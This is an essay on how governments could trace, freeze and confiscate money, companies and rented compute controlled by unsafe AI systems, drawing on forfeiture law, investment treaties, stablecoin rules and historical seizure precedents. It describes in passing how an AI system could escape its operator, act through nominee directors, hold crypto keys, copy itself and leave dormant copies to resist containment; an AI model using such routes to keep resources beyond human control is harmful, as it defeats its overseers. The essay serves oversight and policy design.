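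An account with no owner may be the easiest kind to win in court, although a judgment wouldn't give officials the key to it. American prosecutors can sue property itself, as they did with a house that a woman had bought with money from a drug dealer. The U.S. Supreme Court held in that case that the government doesn't own the property until it wins a judgment, and that until then the owner can raise any defence. If only an AI system had the key to an account, there might be nobody to raise one. Officials would still have to connect the money to an offence, which could be difficult if the system had earned it by selling honest work. Many legal systems also give ownerless property to the state even when there was no wrongdoing, though often only after years of inactivity. If an operator claimed the account, the case would become an ordinary ownership dispute, and any theft victims would have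 claims of their own.

A supporter's own property is the most sensitive target. Confiscation works well for money that the supporter holds for the AI system or has earned from helping it. Christiano seems to suggest taking the rest of the supporter's wealth too when he writes of expropriating "sympathetic humans", but that would require a much harsher law. The US has such a law for terrorism, under which the government can take all the assets of anyone who plans or commits a terrorist crime.

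### What a government could punish supporters for

The US ban on helping foreign terrorist organisations is the closest model for a law on supporters. It is a crime to "knowingly" give such a group material support, as FIRE's *Eric H. Holder, Jr., Attorney General, et al. v. Humanitarian Law Project* explains. The Secretary of State decides which groups the ban covers, and courts can review the decision. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach a Kurdish armed group, the PKK, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid even this, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. To be convicted, a supporter must know that the group is officially listed or engages in terrorism, but doesn't have to want its attacks to succeed.

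If that reasoning applied to AI, a government could punish someone who knowingly held a listed system's money, signed documents for it or paid for its servers. Good intentions would be no defence, even for a supporter who sincerely believed that the system was harmless or deserved to be free.

The same ruling protects people who only speak. *Political Speech in the 21st Century* notes that the Court relied on an assurance that the law doesn't reach "independent advocacy". Under other American cases, a government can punish someone for belonging to a group only if that person is active in it and intends to further its illegal aims. It can punish a call to break the law only if the call is likely to cause a crime almost immediately. People could therefore still legally argue that an unsafe system should own property, or join a club that promotes this view. They could also hold shares in the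 system's developer, unless the law had made that investment a crime.

The line between help and speech is less clear than this suggests. When Jimmy Carter's foundation monitored Lebanon's 2009 election, it met Hezbollah, which is on the US list, to explain what its monitors would look for. In *First Amendment's Borders*, David Cole, who represented the Humanitarian Law Project, reads the law as making this criminal "expert advice" (Cole 2012). An AI version of the law could make it a crime for safety researchers to correspond with a listed system to study it, or for a lawyer to contest its listing. It would need exceptions for both.

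There is also a good chance that the precedent wouldn't apply to AI systems. The Court relied heavily on foreign policy and said it was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations. An AI system built in California is neither foreign nor an organisation. Listing a model with public weights would create another problem, because thousands of people might be running copies for homework or office work. A workable offence would have to require that a person knew of the listing and was helping a particular copy keep or gain resources for itself.

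### Foreign owners and investment treaties

Foreign owners may have another remedy. States have signed more than 2,000 investment treaties, many of which let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host state before arbitrators. Global Issues' *Uruguay's Victory over Philip Morris* (2016) explains that an investor can do so if, among other things, the state's policies amount to expropriation. The arbitrators usually can't cancel the policy, but they can award damages, which the investor can try to collect from the state's assets in other countries.

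The tobacco company Philip Morris used a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to challenge two of Uruguay's rules. One allowed only a single variant of each cigarette brand, and the other required health warnings on 80% of the front and back of each packet. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* reports that the tribunal dismissed every claim. The tribunal found that the rules weren't an indirect expropriation because the business had kept enough of its value. It also found that they were a valid use of Uruguay's "police powers", a state's ordinary power to protect the public, because Uruguay had acted in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim.

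By the same reasoning, arbitrators would probably uphold a rule that models must pass a safety test. A complete ban is harder to predict, because it would leave the developer with little and the state would have to rely on police powers alone. Arbitrators would also want evidence that the danger was real, and experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is unsafe, whereas doctors had known for decades that smoking kills.

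A state that defeats an investor's claim can still spend years and millions of dollars doing so. Philip Morris filed a claim against Uruguay over its tobacco rules in February 2010 and lost in July 2016. The company had to reimburse about $7 million, or 70% of Uruguay's costs, so Uruguay paid roughly $3 million to defend lawful rules. A poor country that hosted a foreign company's data centre might decide that seizing it isn't worth the risk of a similar claim.

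States could write a new treaty to override older investment treaties. International law generally gives priority to the later of two treaties on the same subject, but only between states that belong to both. A state that stays out of the new treaty could therefore protect unsafe assets in other countries as well as its own, because its investors would keep their rights under the old treaties. Leaving an investment treaty is slow, because many protect existing investments for another 10 or 20 years after a state leaves. Members can agree to cancel that protection among themselves, as most EU states did in 2020.

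A binding Security Council decision would be a stronger legal ground than an ordinary treaty, since the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and Kadi won his challenge to an EU asset freeze even though the EU was carrying out a Security Council decision. No treaty would free the US government from the Takings Clause either, because American courts don't let treaties override the Constitution.

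The United States and China have the most at stake, but they have no investment treaty with each other, so they would be less exposed to investors' claims than smaller countries. But a company can sometimes sue through a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty. Philip Morris tried this against Australia through a Hong Kong company, and arbitrators refused to hear the case because Philip Morris had moved ownership of its Australian business to that company when the dispute was already foreseeable.

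### Who would resist

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group started in 2025, opposes rules much milder than confiscation. It began with more than $100 million, much of it from the large technology investor Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

A seizure would also cost many ordinary people money. In late 2025 seven large technology companies, most of them spending heavily on AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Pension funds that follow the index would lose value if these companies' shares fell. Workers who had never heard of an unsafe model might therefore oppose a seizure, and could fairly say they had no part in choosing the model. Compensating small shareholders would reduce their losses, but it would cost money. The risk of these losses is also a reason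 to act early, before many people's savings depend on an unsafe system's earnings.

A state may resist action against a profitable company it hosts, even when the state would receive the money. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland wanted to stay attractive to multinationals, so it fought the order in court until it lost in 2024. A country whose economy relied on data centres might fight an order to close them just as hard.

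### When "unsafe" is a pretext

A government could also be too eager to take property. In 2004 Russia used enormous tax bills to force the sale of the main oil-producing unit of Yukos, whose head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had opposed President Putin. State-owned Rosneft ended up with the unit. In 2014 arbitrators found that the real aim was to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded its shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay. Safety would be a better pretext than tax because outsiders would find a safety claim harder to check.

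A milder form of this danger has arisen in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" under two statutes. It took none of Anthropic's property, but it barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

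Two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them in August. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also thought the Pentagon's continued attempts to work with Anthropic were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson objected that the government could now label any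 contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

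A law on unsafe AI could hardly require proof that the developer had a bad motive, since a well-meaning company can build a model that cheats its users. The law would have to depend on what the model does, which is the kind of test that gave the Pentagon so much freedom. Owners would then need protection against the government's motives. A court should be able to ask whether officials treated similar models alike and whether they acted as if they believed their own warnings.

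Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessors help to establish that its risks are unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The June export order met neither condition. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could find too.

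An outside tester could have run the same test on every comparable model and published the result. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict the other models. It lifted the order about two and a half weeks later, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That sounds more like a test of loyalty than of safety. Anthropic gains from rules that make it harder to withdraw its products, and outside testers can depend on the companies or governments that pay them, but neither is a good reason to leave the decision to officials with no published standard.

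A right to be heard offers limited protection when the hearing can come after the government has acted. The appeals court in Washington decided that a later hearing was enough in Anthropic's case, and the European judges accepted the same for a first freeze. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief that it received one determination 16 days after its date. There is good reason to act without warning, because an AI system could move cryptocurrency within seconds of receiving one. But Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory, and few companies could survive that long without access to their money. If a freeze lapsed after, say, 30 days unless a judge had seen the evidence, governments could still act without warning, but the freeze would do less damage.

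Musser recommends that laws give owners a way to claim compensation, ideally through arbitration before going to court. His main aim is to keep courts from striking down disclosure rules. In the tobacco case, the judges invalidated a whole statute partly because it had no procedure for claiming compensation. Having to compensate owners would also make false accusations expensive, though a government determined to cripple a rival might be willing to pay.

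States could remove some of the temptation to seize property by not keeping what they take. American police often keep part of the property they confiscate, and critics have long argued that this encourages police to take more. Virginia, by contrast, gained no timber from the cedar owners. An AI agreement could require members to delete seized models and put seized money into a shared fund, and forbid them to give either to a competing developer. In the growth model, states would give up very little by doing this while unsafe systems hold a small share of the world's resources.

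## Tracing, freezing and seizing the resources

Even when the law lets officials confiscate an asset, they have to find it, freeze it, win a court order and collect it. Much of this depends on private companies and on officials in other countries, as a hypothetical case shows. An operator in state A runs an unsafe AI system that controls $50 million. Of this, $20 million is in stablecoins, cryptocurrency that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money. Another $20 million belongs to a company in state B, whose nominee director signs whatever the system proposes. The company has $15 million in the bank and $5 million worth of AI chips, or about 160 H100s at 2025 prices. The last $10 million is prepaid credit with a cloud company in state C, where the system runs.

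We assume that the operator knows what the system is doing and helps it, and that all three states have made such help a crime, so there is a legal ground for confiscation.

| Step | Stablecoins | Company in B | Rented compute in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Police follow payments on the public ledger | Officials check the company register and bank records | The cloud company checks its bills and logs |
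| Freeze | The issuer blocks the address | The bank holds payments, then a judge freezes the account | The cloud company suspends the customer |
| Court order | A court in the issuer's country | A court in B, usually enforcing an order from A | A court in C |
| Transfer | The issuer cancels the coins and creates new ones for the government | The bank pays out and police collect the chips | The cloud company refunds unused credit |
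| Disposal | The government exchanges the coins for money | B sells the chips and shares the proceeds with A | C shares the refund and has the model deleted |

### The stablecoins

Anyone can read the ledger that records stablecoin payments, so police in A could follow the $20 million from one address (roughly like an account number) to the next. The ledger contains no names, so police usually get a name from a business that checked its customer's identity, such as the exchange where the operator bought the coins. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, describes an American case in which investigators traced more than $400 million of illicit transactions this way and a court accepted the analysis as reliable evidence (FATF, 2025). Tracing takes longer if the money has passed through several cryptocurrencies or through businesses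 that keep poor records.

Freezing the coins is technically simple once police know the address that holds them. The issuer controls the program that tracks the coins and can add the address to a blocklist. The AI system would still have its private key, but transfers from that address would fail. The issuer can later delete ("burn") the coins and create the same number at an address the government controls.

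Under the US *GENIUS Act* (2025), an American company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to obey a "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn or block them, and does obey. The order must come from a court or federal agency acting under US federal law. It must identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", so an order to block everything an AI system owns would probably be too vague. The Treasury should try to coordinate with the issuer before blocking a foreigner's coins, but it doesn't have to give notice.

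Issuers must also look for suspicious transactions, as banks do, and certify that they have set up programmes against money laundering and sanctions violations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But they may not be good at spotting an AI system, because coins change hands many times after the first sale. Under rules the Treasury proposed in April 2026, an issuer would generally check the identity of only those customers who deal with it directly, but it would have to be able to block coins held by anyone, as Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains. An issuer could therefore block an AI system's address within minutes of an order, but it would probably need somebody else to find the address.

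The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The main federal bank regulator issued its final rule in October 2026 but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. That separate rule was still a proposal in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). The Treasury wants it to apply 12 months after it becomes final, so it is very unlikely to apply to issuers before the end of 2027.

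Some issuers have been freezing coins for years without this law. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million during an investigation of investment scams. American prosecutors did not ask a court to confiscate the money until 19 months later, but the scammers could not spend it in the meantime.

The GENIUS Act recognises only American orders, so if A is another country and the issuer is American, A must ask the United States to obtain an order or persuade the issuer to act voluntarily. Either way, the case now involves a fourth country. If the issuer is foreign, American crypto businesses cannot legally offer its coins unless it can and will obey American orders. An issuer that doesn't need American customers could ignore this rule, and a state that wanted to shelter unsafe AI could host such an issuer.

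The job would be much harder if the $20 million were in bitcoin, which has no issuer to block an address. Bitcoin moves only with its private key, so officials must find the key or wait until the coins reach an exchange that will cooperate. They have done this with very large sums:

- In 2022 American investigators recovered about 94,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex, then worth about $3.6 billion. They had decrypted a file of keys in a suspect's cloud storage.
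- London police took control of 61,000 bitcoin from a fraudster whose home they first searched in 2018. She pleaded guilty in 2025, when the coins were worth more than £5 billion.
- In October 2025 American prosecutors filed to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, which they linked to scam compounds in Cambodia.

In the first two cases, a person had kept the keys somewhere police could search. An AI system's key would also have to be stored on a computer, possibly one of the cloud company's in C. If the company wiped its computers before anyone copied them, it could destroy the only copy of the key, and nobody could ever spend the coins. The system would lose the money, but officials would have no coins to return to any victims. A court could order the operator to pay the same amount out of other property, if the operator had any. If officials do get the key, they should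 move the coins to their own address immediately, because another copy of the system may have the same key.

### The company in state B

B's company register would list the nominee director but might not show who controls the company. International standards define a company's "beneficial owner" as the human who ultimately owns or controls it. If nobody fits, the company names a senior manager instead. The register could therefore name either the operator or the nominee, and either entry could be correct without revealing that an AI makes the decisions. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) suggests inferring who really controls a company from the circumstances and, where possible, prosecuting nominees to get evidence. For this company, the best evidence would probably be messages in which the director receives instructions and never questions them.

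Police in A would first pass the information to B informally, perhaps through the two countries' financial intelligence units, the offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious payments. Since 2023, FATF's standards have required countries to be able to suspend a suspicious transaction for a limited time. In some countries an official can do this without a judge. B could then ask a judge to freeze the account without telling the company, which could contest the freeze afterwards.

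The chips are the easiest asset to seize, since police can unplug and remove 160 of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a cluster this large to be at a declared site, so inspectors might already know where it was. But chips lose value as better ones come out. If the case took several years, B might want to sell them early, and a company that won its case would then get money back instead of its chips. B would also need to make sure the buyer was not another front for the system.

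For a permanent transfer, A would normally use mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another to gather evidence or enforce a court order. Many states help only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law, so a treaty that defined a shared offence would make this much easier. FATF doesn't want B's court to repeat A's investigation. The court should mostly check that the affected people had notice and a fair hearing, and that A's order is final. Creditors, employees and the nominee might claim part of the company's money.

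FATF now requires countries to be able to confiscate property without a conviction. The requirement is meant for cases where prosecution is impossible or impractical, which would include those where an AI system has outlasted or escaped its operator.

According to the guidance, a confiscation request sent without prior contact is the least likely to succeed. Ten regional networks put asset recovery officials in touch, so the requesting state can ask what the other state's courts require before sending anything formal. Once the court has ruled, the state holding the assets can deduct its costs, and the two states can divide the rest under a standing agreement or one they negotiate for the case. Reaching an agreement may take a long time if both governments want the money or want to keep an AI industry.

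### The rented compute in state C

Cloud companies already have most of the tools they would need. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes storage services that hold model weights, logging services that help investigate incidents, and access controls over who or what can use a machine. The company in C could find the account from the operator's payments and suspend it in minutes. It would be less likely to discover the problem on its own, because a diversion of earnings may look like ordinary customer work.

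Unlike money in a bank, prepaid compute is used up as the system runs. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, $10 million would keep about 570 H100s running for a year, at about $27,000 a day. A court order that arrived after ten months would recover at most $1.7 million, because the system would already have used the other $8.3 million. C could claim only the unused credit, not the chips, because the chips belong to the cloud company, which has done nothing wrong. Suspending the account the same day would therefore be far more useful than a perfect judgment a year later.

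Before the company deletes anything, investigators would want copies of the storage and, if possible, of the working memory. These might contain private keys, the names of helpers and signs of other accounts. Investigators would need to guard the copies because they would include the dangerous model.

Closing the account would not stop a copy elsewhere. Officials who seize a machine deprive the system of its chips, but the same model weights may remain on another machine. The operator may have a backup in A, and the system may have copied itself to a fourth country. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on many devices and start again when officials relax their controls. A surviving copy would still need chips, so keeping the money frozen would make it harder for the copy to run, unless it stole computing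 power or had supporters willing to provide or pay for it.

### Emergency plans

Researchers planning for an AI outside human control have focused more on computers than on money. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Their summary recommends that governments track compute and that developers, AI safety institutes and government departments coordinate better across borders, but none of its recommendations mentions money.

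Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Money isn't on the list, which makes sense for a system that has its own factories and power stations, but the system in C depends on a customer paying the bill. Gruetzemacher's response to a serious incident includes cutting off compute and coordinating internationally. In the worst case, it includes shutting down power grids, which would catastrophically harm people who depend on them. A freeze is a much less harmful measure to try first, and it uses officials and procedures that already exist.

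Another RAND researcher, Michael Vermeer, examines three ways the United States might act alone against an AI that had spread around the world. It could set off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, shut down the internet, or use specialised AI tools to hunt down the AI. Nobody would use the first two against an AI with $50 million. They are for cases where containment has failed, which a working system of freezes should make less likely.

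International cooperation also depends on agreeing on what has happened. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Officials in B might suspect that A had invented the AI story to ruin a competitor. A freeze has an advantage here because FATF's threshold for suspending a payment is only reasonable suspicion of a link to crime, so B could hold the money for a few days while it checked.

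### The cost of delay

A freeze in one country can prompt the system to move its assets in the others. A, B, C and the stablecoin issuer's government would therefore have to prepare together and act within the same hour or so, and any one of them could delay the rest. Banks and cloud companies would also have to avoid tipping off the operator, and would probably want protection from lawsuits for complying.

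Formal requests between countries are much slower. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for legal assistance. If B took that long to freeze the company's $20 million and the system kept reinvesting it, the money would grow to about $26 million in the slower tenfold case of the growth model and nearly $36 million in the faster one. Permanent recovery can take far longer. Switzerland froze money belonging to the deposed Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, but most of it didn't reach the Philippines until 2004.

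The long wait after a freeze does less harm than a short wait before one, because frozen money can't be reinvested. A treaty on unsafe AI could therefore achieve most of its benefit by requiring members to freeze assets targeted by other members within hours, and letting courts decide who owns them. To protect innocent companies, a freeze would still have to expire quickly unless a judge approved it.

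### How much authorities confiscate today

Confiscation of criminal money is the closest large-scale test, and the results are poor. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that organised crime in the European Union takes in at least €139 billion a year, and that authorities confiscate less than 2% of criminal proceeds. In a working paper, Cyprus, which held the EU's rotating presidency, said confiscation is difficult because money moves quickly and criminals operate across borders. Justice ministers who met in January 2026 hope that a 2024 directive, which lets authorities seize unexplained wealth, will help.

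The rate is a rough estimate because criminals' revenue isn't reported. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* quotes a report that put seized funds at between 2.2% and 4.4% of the revenue from nine criminal markets. According to the report, there was no fully reliable data and even its higher revenue estimate was too low, so the true rate was probably lower.

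Authorities also fail to confiscate some of what they freeze. Between 2010 and 2014, EU authorities froze 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds but confiscated only 1.1%, according to Statewatch's *Crime pays well, says Europol report* (2016). Some recent estimates don't separate frozen money from confiscated money, so they can't show whether authorities have improved much since then.

Results elsewhere are no better. FATF evaluates both countries' laws and how well they recover criminal assets in practice, and has found that more than 80% of countries recover assets with low or moderate effectiveness. A similar finding in 2021 led FATF to strengthen its standards in 2023, according to RUSI's *Boosting the FATF's Global Asset Recovery Responses*. Countries have had little time to use the new powers, so their results may improve.

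### Comparing this with the growth model

The 2% is not directly comparable to the seizure rates in the growth model, because it is a share of one year's criminal income, while the model's rate is a share of everything unsafe systems own. So although in the model a rate of less than 1% is enough to contain a 10% productivity advantage, the 2% does not show that authorities already seize enough to do so.

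Restating the model this way makes the comparison fairer. Suppose unsafe systems own $100 million and grow at 40% a year, while everyone else grows at 4%. The unsafe systems gain $40 million in a year and can keep $4 million of it without increasing their relative share. Authorities must take the other $36 million, or 90% of the year's gains. In general, the required share of gains is 1 − g/u, where u is the growth rate of unsafe holdings and g is the growth rate elsewhere, so it depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

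| Productivity advantage of unsafe AI | Share of holdings to seize each year | Share of the year's gains to seize |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 26% to 45% | 90% |
| Twofold | 3.7% to 8.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.4% to 0.9% | 9% |

On this measure, taking 2% of gains would offset an advantage of only about 2%. Offsetting even the small gap that Christiano thinks society can probably handle would require a rate more than four times as high.

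The comparison is somewhat unfair to the police, because estimates of criminal proceeds are closer to sales than to profits. If criminals kept a fifth of their sales as profit, 2% of sales would equal 10% of profits, just enough for the 10% advantage. If they kept half, 2% of sales would equal only 4% of profits, which is too little. Criminals also spend much of their profit on houses, cars and holidays. An AI system has no use for these, so if it reinvested almost everything, it would be harder to hold back than a drug gang with the same income.

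The big bitcoin seizures do little to change this, although the $15 billion American case is several times what EU authorities confiscate in a year. A seizure that large reduces the stock of criminal wealth once, while in the model authorities must take a steady share every year. They can't count on finding another fortune that size in one place.

Tax offers a more hopeful comparison. Most rich countries tax company profits at between 15% and 30%, well above the 9% needed to offset a 10% advantage. Governments can collect that much because most companies have known owners, keep accounts and want to stay in business. If unsafe AI earned its money through companies like these, the authorities might find it fairly easily, and ordinary administration could offset a modest advantage. But a tax at these rates leaves owners with most of their profits. If states took 50% or 90%, owners would have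 a much stronger reason to move the money to a state that didn't cooperate, and the authorities would again have to search for it as they do for criminal money.

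## Precedents for taking or sharing resources across borders

States have sometimes taken far more property than police forces do, including from owners protected by other governments. In the nineteenth century, Britain and its treaty partners condemned hundreds of slave ships. After the Second World War, the Allies tried to take German wealth held in neutral countries, and since 2022 Western governments have frozen about €300 billion of Russian assets. States also tried to agree on how to share the resources of the deep seabed before anyone had taken them.

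### The slave-trade courts

Britain banned its own subjects from the slave trade in 1807, although British ships had carried more than half of the trade in the preceding years. The Royal Navy at first seized foreign slave ships on its own authority, but Britain found it needed other governments' consent. From 1817 it signed treaties with Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands and later Brazil, among others. The treaties set up courts with judges from both countries and let each country's warships search the other's merchant ships. According to Martinez's *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008), the courts heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people.

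A naval captain with reasonable grounds for suspicion could send an officer to search a ship. If the officer found captives, the captain put a small crew aboard and sent the ship to the nearest court, most often the one in Sierra Leone. A registrar questioned witnesses from both ships, and one judge from each country then considered the evidence. If the judges disagreed, the court drew lots to pick one of two arbitrators, who cast the deciding vote. Nobody could appeal. The treaties aimed for a verdict within 20 days, but some cases took months, and in almost every case some captives died before the verdict.

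When a court condemned a ship, it freed the captives, auctioned the ship and split the proceeds between the two governments. Much of the money usually went to the captors as a reward. If the court found the capture unlawful, the ship sailed on with its captives, and the judges could make the captor compensate the owner.

Martinez's figures for five locations add up to 567 ships condemned and 56 released. (The Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone reported 501 condemnations there by 1845, slightly more than her 484.) The system was less joint than it looked. The Anglo-Brazilian court in Sierra Leone heard 109 cases, and British judges decided 81 of them alone because no Brazilian judge was present. In ten others the two judges disagreed, and each time the arbitrator sided with the judge from his own country, so the outcome depended on which arbitrator was drawn.

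Traders could also buy back what the courts had taken. The Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone described one case in their report for 1840. Someone had bought the *Republicano*, a condemned Brazilian ship, and fitted it out again under the Spanish flag. The navy seized it again in the same harbour, but the court eventually gave it back. Officials later broke up some ships and sold them in pieces. States that auctioned seized AI chips might likewise have to choose between selling them intact and breaking them up first.

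The treaties differed, and slave traders exploited the differences. A ship might carry both French and Portuguese flags, raising the Portuguese one when a French warship appeared and the French one when a British warship did. Until 1842 the Portuguese treaty covered only ships north of the equator. The *Maria da Gloria* was carrying more than 400 captives when a British ship caught it. The court in Rio de Janeiro refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, and the court in Sierra Leone released it because it had been captured too far south. The ship then set off across the Atlantic again with its captives.

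At first the courts in Sierra Leone, Havana and Rio could condemn only ships with captives on board. In 1835 Spain accepted an "equipment clause", which let the courts condemn a ship for carrying shackles, planks for a slave deck, or far more food and water than its crew needed. Fewer slave traders then used the Spanish flag, and many more used the Portuguese flag. Britain began seizing Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839, and Portugal accepted a similar clause in 1842. More traders then sailed under no flag at all. Any navy could board a ship without a flag, but the ship's crew had a better chance of escaping trial at home.

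An agreement on unsafe AI would probably need its own equipment clause, so that officials could act before a system had gained many resources. The evidence would be harder to interpret than shackles on a merchant ship, which have few innocent uses, because crypto wallets, nominee directors and rented servers are all common in honest business.

At the courts' peak in the 1830s and early 1840s, about one in five or six known slave voyages came before them. The true share was probably lower, because historians know of some voyages only from court records. If traders lost a fifth of their ships, they had to earn 25% more from each of the rest to make up for it. Slave prices rose significantly during these years, and the trade continued.

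The Atlantic slave trade ended when governments closed the markets on land. Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850, under British pressure. The trade to Cuba collapsed after the United States accepted searches of its ships and mixed courts in 1862. This removed the last flag that had protected slave ships from search and persuaded Cuban officials that the trade would end. The new Anglo-American courts never heard a case. The treaties' effect is hard to separate from that of changing attitudes, but naval seizures alone clearly weren't enough.

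Martinez cites an estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years, including lost trade. In the 1840s the patrols used between a sixth and a quarter of the Royal Navy's ships.

### Safehaven and the Swiss agreement

In 1944 the US government started the Safehaven programme to find German assets in neutral countries. Its purpose was close to Christiano's reason for wanting to expropriate unsafe AI. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a later US government history, quotes an official, Klaus, who thought the flight of money was one of the programme's less important concerns. He worried more that Germany would use neutral countries to preserve the "assets, skills and research" it would need to rearm.

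The largest dispute was with Switzerland. According to FCIT's *Postwar Allied-Swiss Negotiations*, a State Department text, American estimates of German assets there ranged from $250 million to $750 million. American officials also thought the Swiss National Bank had bought at least $200 million in gold that Germany had looted from occupied countries.

The Allies had a weak legal case, because defeating Germany gave them no authority over Swiss banks, so they appealed to Switzerland's conscience. Switzerland answered that Germany had owned the gold as spoils of war. The Allies' real leverage was economic. The United States had frozen Swiss assets on its territory, and the Allies had blacklisted companies that had traded with Germany. Dodis' *The Washington Agreement of 1946* (2016), which draws on Swiss diplomatic papers, quotes the chief Swiss negotiator admitting that the Allies could make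 life "quite miserable" for his country. But Britain and France wanted to resume trade with Switzerland, and Britain had already rejected sanctions.

Under the agreement of May 1946, Switzerland paid 250 million francs ($58 million) in gold "without recognition of a legal obligation". It also promised to sell German assets, which it would identify itself, and give the Allies half the proceeds.

Switzerland paid the gold promptly but delayed the rest. It said it couldn't proceed until the two sides had agreed on an exchange rate for German marks, and later demanded compensation for the German owners. Meanwhile the United States gave up its leverage by releasing frozen Swiss assets. It began almost as soon as the agreement was signed, and had released more than $1.1 billion by the end of 1948. It also cared less about punishing Germany once it wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet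 Union.

In 1952 the Allies accepted a lump sum of $28 million from Switzerland, between 4% and 11% of the American estimates. West Germany agreed to reimburse the Swiss. According to the news agency JTA, a panel of historians concluded decades later that Swiss authorities had evaded the agreement.

An AI agreement could avoid the worst of these mistakes fairly easily. A government that freezes a host state's assets to make it cooperate should release them in stages, as the host hands over what it promised. It would also be better not to let the host alone decide which assets count.

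### Interhandel

The United States did much better with German property on its own soil, although it took 22 years to settle the largest case. In 1942 it seized nearly all the shares of General Aniline and Film, an American company that made dyes and photographic products. A Swiss holding company, later called Interhandel, formally owned most of the shares, but American officials believed it was a front for the German chemical giant I.G. Farben.

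The International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)* (1959) explains that it was undisputed that the German company I.G. Farben had controlled the American company General Aniline through the Swiss company Interhandel until 1940. Switzerland said I.G. Farben and Interhandel had then cut their ties. Swiss investigators agreed, and in 1948 a Swiss review body lifted a freeze on Interhandel's assets. The United States replied that a Swiss decision had no effect on property in America.

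Interhandel sued in Washington. The court ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records, but Swiss secrecy law made it a crime to hand some of them over. The judge dismissed the case because some records were missing, but the US Supreme Court revived it in 1958. Switzerland had also taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1959, by nine votes to six, that Interhandel must finish its case in the American courts first.

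No court ever decided who had really controlled the company. *Settlement of Interhandel Case (1964)* records that the United States and Interhandel agreed to sell General Aniline and split the proceeds from the disputed 89% of the seized shares equally. The United States would keep the proceeds from the other 11% and receive $23.9 million from Interhandel for taxes and expenses. The government sold the shares in 1965 for more than $329 million, according to the Court of Claims' *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971). On those terms, the United States received about $207 million (63%) and Interhandel about $122 million.

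The dispute is the clearest warning of how hard it can be to prove whom a nominee acts for. A government with captured German files, a cooperative former enemy and two decades to investigate couldn't prove who stood behind one Swiss company. I.G. Farben had directors, letters and bank records, whereas an AI system could give its instructions through a program that the nominee deleted afterwards, and the nominee might not know whose instructions they were.

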